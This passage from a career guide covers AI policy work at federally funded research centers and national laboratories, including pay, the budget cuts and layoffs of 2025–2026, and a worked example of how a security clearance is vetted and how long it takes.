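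Public advocacy is even harder. 80,000 Hours says think tanks probably offer more scope for advocacy than the civil service and less than party politics. FFRDC staff are closer to civil servants in this respect. People often reply that private advice can do more than public argument, because officials may accept criticism in a memo that they would resent in a newspaper. That is plausible, and it fits Walter Valdivia's point about the value of a guaranteed reader. But an analyst may never find out whether a memo changed anything, and can't easily prove to the next employer that it did.

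Some of these jobs are far from Washington. The DOE Office of Science's *HR1 FY2025 AI investments*, a list of AI research awards, includes projects at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne in Illinois, and Berkeley and Stanford in California. Researchers there can build a strong scientific reputation, but they can't easily meet congressional staff in person. People who want Washington contacts would do better at IDA's policy institute, MITRE's headquarters in Virginia or RAND's Washington office.

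These jobs can also pay much less than AI companies do. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal salary cap, which is just under $200,000. In November 2025, RAND offered $88,000 to $145,200 for a technical AI policy researcher. For someone who could get an AI company's offer, the difference over three years may be more than half a million dollars.

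### Budgets and layoffs

Working for a contractor does not protect staff from federal cuts. The clearest case is IDA, which had long supplied analysis to the Pentagon office that tests weapons. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended its contractor support, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. Hegseth called much of the office's work redundant and expected to save over $300 million a year. IDA lost all its tasks for the office, which it had thought unlikely, and its president told staff that it could not sustain its current size. When CBS News reported this, IDA had decided to shrink but had not yet dismissed anyone.

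Other employers also cut staff in 2025 and 2026:

| Employer | Date | Layoffs | What the employer said or what preceded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Announced April 2025 | 442 in Virginia, out of about 10,000 staff worldwide | Agencies had cancelled 11 contracts; MITRE cited costs and "present and future challenges" |
| RAND | October 2025 | 192 worldwide, 73 of them in Santa Monica | A return to the staffing levels of a few years earlier |
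| National Laboratory of the Rockies | May 2025 and February 2026 | 114, then 134 | In 2026, funding constraints, budget uncertainty and program changes |

The MITRE figures come from JoJack (2025), *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, and the RAND figures from Casuso (2025), *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*. RAND's cuts in Santa Monica reached research jobs, including seven policy analysts, five policy researchers and three engineers. RAND did not publicly blame federal budgets. The figures for the third employer, the former National Renewable Energy Laboratory, come from PV Tech's *National Laboratory of the Rockies lays off 130 employees* (2026). CPR News' *National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than 130* (2026) quotes the termination letter.

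The administration's fiscal 2026 request proposed much larger laboratory cuts. It would have reduced the renewable energy laboratory's budget from $686 million to $299 million and Pacific Northwest's from $829 million to $548 million, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Both were reported in July 2025 to be considering around 1,000 layoffs each. The Department of Energy declined to confirm the reports and pointed out that contractors make personnel decisions. Across the laboratories, the proposed cuts would reportedly have led to 3,000 or more layoffs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. Members of Congress objected in a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2025), which put the proposed reduction for the laboratories at 11% from fiscal 2024.

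For fiscal 2027 the department again proposed deep cuts, of 52% at the National Laboratory of the Rockies and roughly 20% at Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Argonne, according to PV Tech's *US DOE proposes 52% cut to National Laboratory of the Rockies funding*. Congress sets the final amounts, but a laboratory that doesn't know its budget may freeze hiring long before Congress votes.

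AI staff are probably less likely than most to lose their funding. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI-for-science projects, largely at national laboratories, including $30 million for one project at Argonne (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). That money favors people who apply AI to science. A small governance team that depends on one sponsor could still lose its funding if that sponsor changes its mind, as happened to IDA's weapons analysts.

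### Critics in Congress

Members of Congress have questioned FFRDCs for decades, and two of their complaints apply to AI work. One is mission creep, where a center expands into fields or takes on clients outside its original purpose. The other is unfair competition, since agencies can give FFRDCs work without inviting companies to bid. A nuclear laboratory that starts testing chatbots for another agency could attract both complaints.

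The best defense of these jobs is that the laboratory can do work companies can't. Gallo reports that in 2016 the Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, concluded that companies could supply most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs. But the board accepted that FFRDCs could still be the right choice for work involving conflicts of interest, confidential data or long experience. Testing whether a model gives dangerous nuclear advice easily meets that standard. Jobs that involve writing general surveys of AI regulation are harder to defend because that work doesn't meet it.

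Congress also limits the centers' growth. Every year since 1993, it has barred the Department of Defense from creating new FFRDCs. According to Gallo, defense officials told government auditors that demand for the existing centers significantly exceeded the annual cap on staff time.

### An example: a machine learning PhD

Suppose a US citizen finishes a PhD in machine learning in December 2026 and wants a federal AI job, perhaps at CAISI, by the end of 2029. IDA's policy fellowship doesn't take PhDs, which leaves four other options.

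| Option | Speed | Access to officials | Freedom to publish | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy laboratory | Could start in 2027, but a federal job is a second step | Good on some projects, mostly with the sponsor | Good for open science, poor for sensitive work | A research career at the laboratory or in industry |
| RAND CAST | Could start in 2027, but a federal job is a second step | Staff may have to find their own readers | Probably the best of the four | Think tanks and AI companies; the job itself ends after three years |
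| Horizon Fellowship | Probably summer 2028 | Very good in an agency or Congress | Depends on the host | Horizon's network; the placement ends after two years at most |
| Direct federal hiring | Anything from months to never | The applicant becomes an official | Needs the agency's approval | Federal experience, but new staff are easier to dismiss |

Applications for the 2027 Horizon fellowship closed on August 30, 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). If the next round keeps the same calendar, this person would apply in August 2027, hear back by about the end of November and start in the summer of 2028. That still leaves more than a year before the deadline. But Horizon also places people in Congress and think tanks, so a fellowship doesn't guarantee time in an agency. The Federation of American Scientists' Impact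 Fellowship uses existing hiring authorities to place technologists in agencies for short tours.

Applying for federal jobs now is the sensible first step. It takes a few weeks of form-filling, and an offer would make the other steps unnecessary. The main risk is being dismissed soon after starting, since AIP reports that the White House directly cut probationary staff in 2025.

This person should apply to CAST and the laboratories at the same time, because replies may take months. If both make offers, CAST looks slightly better for someone set on working in government. The work is closer to policy, more of it can be public, and RAND can at least name former staff in the right agencies. A laboratory is better for someone who would be content to remain a researcher if they didn't get a federal job, or who wants to work on nuclear or other classified testing. A temporary assignment to an agency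 is also simpler from a laboratory, because the law covers FFRDCs by name and CAST isn't one. A researcher who joined a laboratory in mid-2027 could be on loan to an agency by 2028, if the laboratory agreed. Someone in either job would still have time to apply to Horizon in August 2027.

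## Security clearances

A security clearance is the government's decision that someone is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. Many FFRDC and laboratory jobs require one. Getting one usually takes months, and people who aren't US citizens generally can't.

### What "cleared" means

Getting cleared can involve four decisions, and a person can pass one and get stuck at another. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that RAND researchers wrote for the government, explains how these decisions differ.

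- Suitability is whether a person's character and conduct are good enough for government work. For contractors, including FFRDC staff, the same judgment is called fitness. It applies even to jobs with no classified work.
- Eligibility is whether the government trusts the person with classified information. This is what most people mean by a clearance.
- Access to a particular program needs separate approval from the office responsible for it.
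- Need to know limits a person to the information their job requires.

Someone with a Top Secret clearance who tests AI models for hacking skills can't read files on warhead design out of curiosity. They also have to sign a nondisclosure agreement and complete any required security briefing before seeing anything classified.

Information is classified as Secret if its unauthorized release could seriously damage national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material, often about sources and methods, that agencies keep in separate compartments. People need extra approval to see it, though it isn't a level above Top Secret.

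The Department of Energy has its own clearances because a separate law governs information about nuclear weapons. Its Q clearance is roughly equivalent to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret, according to ClearanceJobs (2025), a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances.

The extra approval for SCI can cause a second wait. In March 2026, contractors complained to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), a federal committee on contractor security, that the process had not improved in over a year. A Pentagon official at the meeting described contractors who already had clearances "reading a newspaper" at the government's expense while they waited for the approval. According to the minutes (NISPPAC, 2026), an Air Force pilot program had cut the processing time by 60–80%.

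### From job offer to decision

Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. The process starts with a job that needs one:

1. The employer makes a conditional offer, and a government agency sponsors the candidate.
2. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about their past and may have to give fingerprints. Walsh and colleagues advise answering every question in one's own words, without help from AI.
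3. The government does a first screening. It may then let the person start work or give them an interim clearance.
4. Investigators check records and talk to people, often including the candidate. They collect information but don't make the decision. Most agencies don't use a polygraph, though some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do.
5. An official called an adjudicator weighs the evidence against 13 guidelines. These cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.
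6. A candidate who gets an unfavorable decision can appeal.
7. Someone who gets the clearance enters continuous vetting, which means regular automated record checks and a duty to report certain changes in their life.

Mistakes on the form cause delays. Investigating agencies rejected 2.9% of questionnaires in the spring of 2026, and rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform, wants all vetting to use a simpler form by September 2027.

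The director of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure includes people who already had clearances, so the rate for new applicants could be lower. In the past year, the office had reviewed 1,024 formal statements of the reasons for refusing or revoking a clearance, and rejected 90 of them as factually or legally wrong. A candidate who gets such a statement therefore has good reason to check it carefully.

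The Department of Energy holds its own hearings. In one case, *Personnel Security Hearing* (2026), Harmonick ruled on June 29, about five months after the January 23 filing, which is a long time for an employer to hold a job open.

### How long it takes

The most recent official figures use two different measures. The older one leaves out the slowest 10% of cases, and the newer one includes every case.

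| Cases | Period | Measure | Top Secret or Q | Secret or L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | Reported September 2026 | All cases | 243 days | 197 days |
| Defense contractors | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days |
| Energy contractors | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 141 days | 93 days |
| Whole executive branch | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |
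| Government target | | | 75 days | 40 days |

The two rows for defense contractors come from ClearanceJobs and ClearanceJobs (2026). The Energy row comes from the transcript of the March meeting (NISPPAC, 2026), and the last two rows come from the Performance Accountability Council.

At the end of 2025, on the same measure, a Q clearance took almost three months less than a Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor. Much of the difference seems to come after the investigation. The Department of Energy's adjudicators took about 29 days to decide a Q case. In the latest defense figures, the decision takes 126 days, after a 97-day investigation. Energy was slower in early 2018, when its Top Secret cases took 385 days, according to ClearanceJobs (2018).

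The slow defense decisions reflect a backlog at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which is responsible for 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). By March 2026, about 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases were waiting for a decision because the agency had finished many old investigations at once. The number of new investigations pending then rose too, from 98,000 in January to over 152,000 in the spring, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council's main report shows a smaller rise, to 121,000.

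This backlog probably also affects the defense FFRDCs. NISPPAC (2024) lists an employee of IDA, which operates FFRDCs, among the committee's industry members, so IDA's new staff probably wait in the same queue as other defense contractors' staff. No public figures cover FFRDCs alone. The Energy Department's figures cover the contractor staff at its laboratories. The department makes its own clearance decisions, so DCSA's adjudication backlog shouldn't delay a Q clearance much, but a backlog of investigations could.

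None of these numbers is very precise. GAO, Congress's audit office, found errors in the official statistics for the spring of 2024, including a calculation error at DCSA. It also found that nobody measures some of the waiting at the start of the process. The Energy figures, for example, leave out any wait before the candidate's completed questionnaire goes into the government's system.

The council estimates that about 80% of all workers going through vetting can start work before the final decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes jobs that need no clearance. It also doesn't show how many people in classified jobs can do useful work while they wait.

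### What can go wrong in an investigation

Adjudicators look at the whole person, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and what the person has done since. Walsh and colleagues correct several common misconceptions about what disqualifies people. Their main advice is to disclose everything the form asks for, because hiding a problem is often worse than the problem itself.

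**Foreign relatives and contacts** are a concern because a foreign government might use them to put pressure on the candidate. There is no list of banned countries. Candidates have to report close or continuing contact with foreign nationals, who can be friends as well as family. A relative who has become a US citizen doesn't count as a foreign national, even if they kept their old citizenship. Large investments or property abroad can also be a concern.

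Dual citizens can get clearances regardless of their other country of citizenship. The government-wide rules don't require them to renounce the other citizenship or give up a foreign passport, although some agencies did require this before 2017. An agency can still set additional standards for sensitive jobs.

**Past drug use** doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Adjudicators ask how often and how recently the person used drugs, and whether they intend to again. Current use of illegal drugs is generally disqualifying, including cannabis use in states that have legalized it. Living with someone who uses cannabis can also raise concerns. Cannabidiol (CBD) products are risky because some contain enough THC, the main intoxicating chemical in cannabis, to trigger a positive drug test.

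In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III, a less restrictive category of controlled drugs. Walsh and colleagues treat medical marijuana as illegal under federal law, so their advice on it may need updating. But rescheduling doesn't change the clearance guidelines, and patients should still disclose their use and ask the employer's security office about it. In September the government was still considering whether to reschedule marijuana more broadly, according to *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps'* (Angell, 2026). A bipartisan bill described in *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (Angell, 2026) would stop agencies from denying clearances over past marijuana use, but Congress had only just received it.

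**Debt** matters when it suggests poor judgment or makes someone easier to bribe. Student loans and mortgages that a person is paying on time are generally fine, and one overdue bill is unlikely to matter. Repeatedly ignoring creditors or losing money gambling is more serious.

**Mental health care** doesn't count against a candidate. Adjudicators see getting treatment as a sign of good judgment, and a condition is a concern only if it casts doubt on the candidate's judgment or reliability. Investigators can't freely read medical records, but they may ask a doctor or therapist to confirm that the candidate is stable and reliable.

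"Not automatically disqualifying" is reassuring, but it leaves adjudicators a lot of discretion. The guide doesn't give approval rates for people with, for example, parents in China. Someone with a complicated case should avoid giving up another good job before the decision.

### Jobs for people who aren't US citizens

The basic rule is that only US citizens can get a security clearance. Naturalized citizens are eligible, but permanent residents are not.

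Non-citizens can still do unclassified work if the employer accepts them. Examples include the AI policy residency at RAND CAST and research for publication at a mainly civilian laboratory such as Argonne or Lawrence Berkeley, although laboratories may restrict people from some countries. IDA isn't an option because it requires citizenship. A non-citizen who expects to naturalize within a few years could start in unclassified research and move to classified work later.

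### Changing jobs

A clearance holder can usually change employers without repeating the whole process, as long as the new job needs the same level or a lower one. In the spring of 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took an average of two days to approve such moves within the Department of Defense, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

Moves between departments are less predictable. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's decisions (known as reciprocity), but ClearanceJobs reported in 2025 that some Energy Department projects and types of information may need extra review. An engineer with a Q clearance who moves to a Pentagon job shouldn't have to start again, but the transfer may take longer than two days. The government doesn't yet publish transfer times for the whole executive branch.

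Contractors told the advisory committee in September 2026 that an open alert from continuous vetting could also stop someone from moving to a new program, and that they could not reliably predict how long the government would take to resolve it.

When someone leaves for a job that doesn't need classified access, their clearance may become inactive, but their duty to protect classified information doesn't expire. Their eligibility stays valid for a set period, during which a new sponsor may be able to restore access more easily. Anyone planning to spend a few years at a think tank should ask their security office how long that period is before they leave.

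### Is a clearance good career capital?

A clearance can make someone easier to hire. A defense contractor that needs a person with Top Secret access can wait eight months for a new hire's clearance or hire someone who already has one. Agencies face the same choice. The federal cybersecurity agency, which helps run the new tests of AI models' hacking skills, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A candidate with an active clearance might start sooner.

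A clearance is much less of an advantage in AI policy jobs that don't involve classified information. CAISI's main national security evaluations are unclassified, and so is most think tank work. ClearanceJobs says employers compete aggressively for cleared workers, but it is a recruitment site for those workers and covers the whole defense industry, most of which has nothing to do with AI policy.

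Over a career, secrecy may be a bigger drawback than the more obvious one, the wait for a clearance. An analyst might spend three years on an excellent classified study of how AI models could help build nuclear weapons, and then be able to tell a think tank little more than their job title. Their former manager can vouch for them, but a hiring committee can't read the study. Even an unclassified article may need government review before publication if it touches on the author's classified work. People who have had access to SCI must still submit such writing for review after they leave. If the review takes weeks, an article about a new AI model can be out of date before it is published.

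Clearance holders also have to report many foreign contacts and personal trips abroad, usually before they travel. Under the guideline on outside activities, adjudicators may see a conflict in paid or volunteer work for a group that publishes on defense, foreign affairs or sensitive technology, which could include an AI policy nonprofit. A clearance holder should get permission before taking on a side project with one.

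A clearance is most valuable to people who want to work on intelligence, military AI or nuclear risks. For others it is a useful extra, but a poor reason to choose a job they wouldn't otherwise want.

### An example: waiting for a Q clearance

Suppose the machine learning PhD from the earlier example, a US citizen, accepts a conditional offer from a nuclear weapons laboratory on January 4, 2027. The job requires a Q clearance. The candidate spends eleven days gathering old addresses and details of foreign contacts, and submits the questionnaire on January 15.

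At the Department of Energy's average for late 2025, the case would go like this:

| Stage | Days | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 4 | January 19, 2027 |
| Investigation | 108 | May 7, 2027 |
| Decision | 29 | June 5, 2027 |

That average excludes the slowest tenth of cases, so a June decision is somewhat optimistic. If the case took 243 days, the latest average for defense contractors seeking Top Secret clearances, the decision would come on September 15. The candidate should have enough money or other work to last until then. The laboratory may also need to approve access to a particular program after granting the clearance.

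The best first step is to ask whether the laboratory lets new staff begin with unclassified work. Some laboratories allow this for certain jobs, and the candidate could then spend the spring learning the laboratory's software and meeting colleagues. If the laboratory doesn't allow it, a short research contract at the university would bring in some money. The spring would also be a good time to publish the remaining parts of the thesis, before any new work needs review.

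In the meantime, the candidate should answer investigators quickly, report any change of address and avoid cannabis. They should also keep applying for other jobs, since the offer is conditional and the laboratory could lose funding for the position. If there is still no decision by August 2027, they could apply for the next round of the Horizon Fellowship, which will probably be open then.
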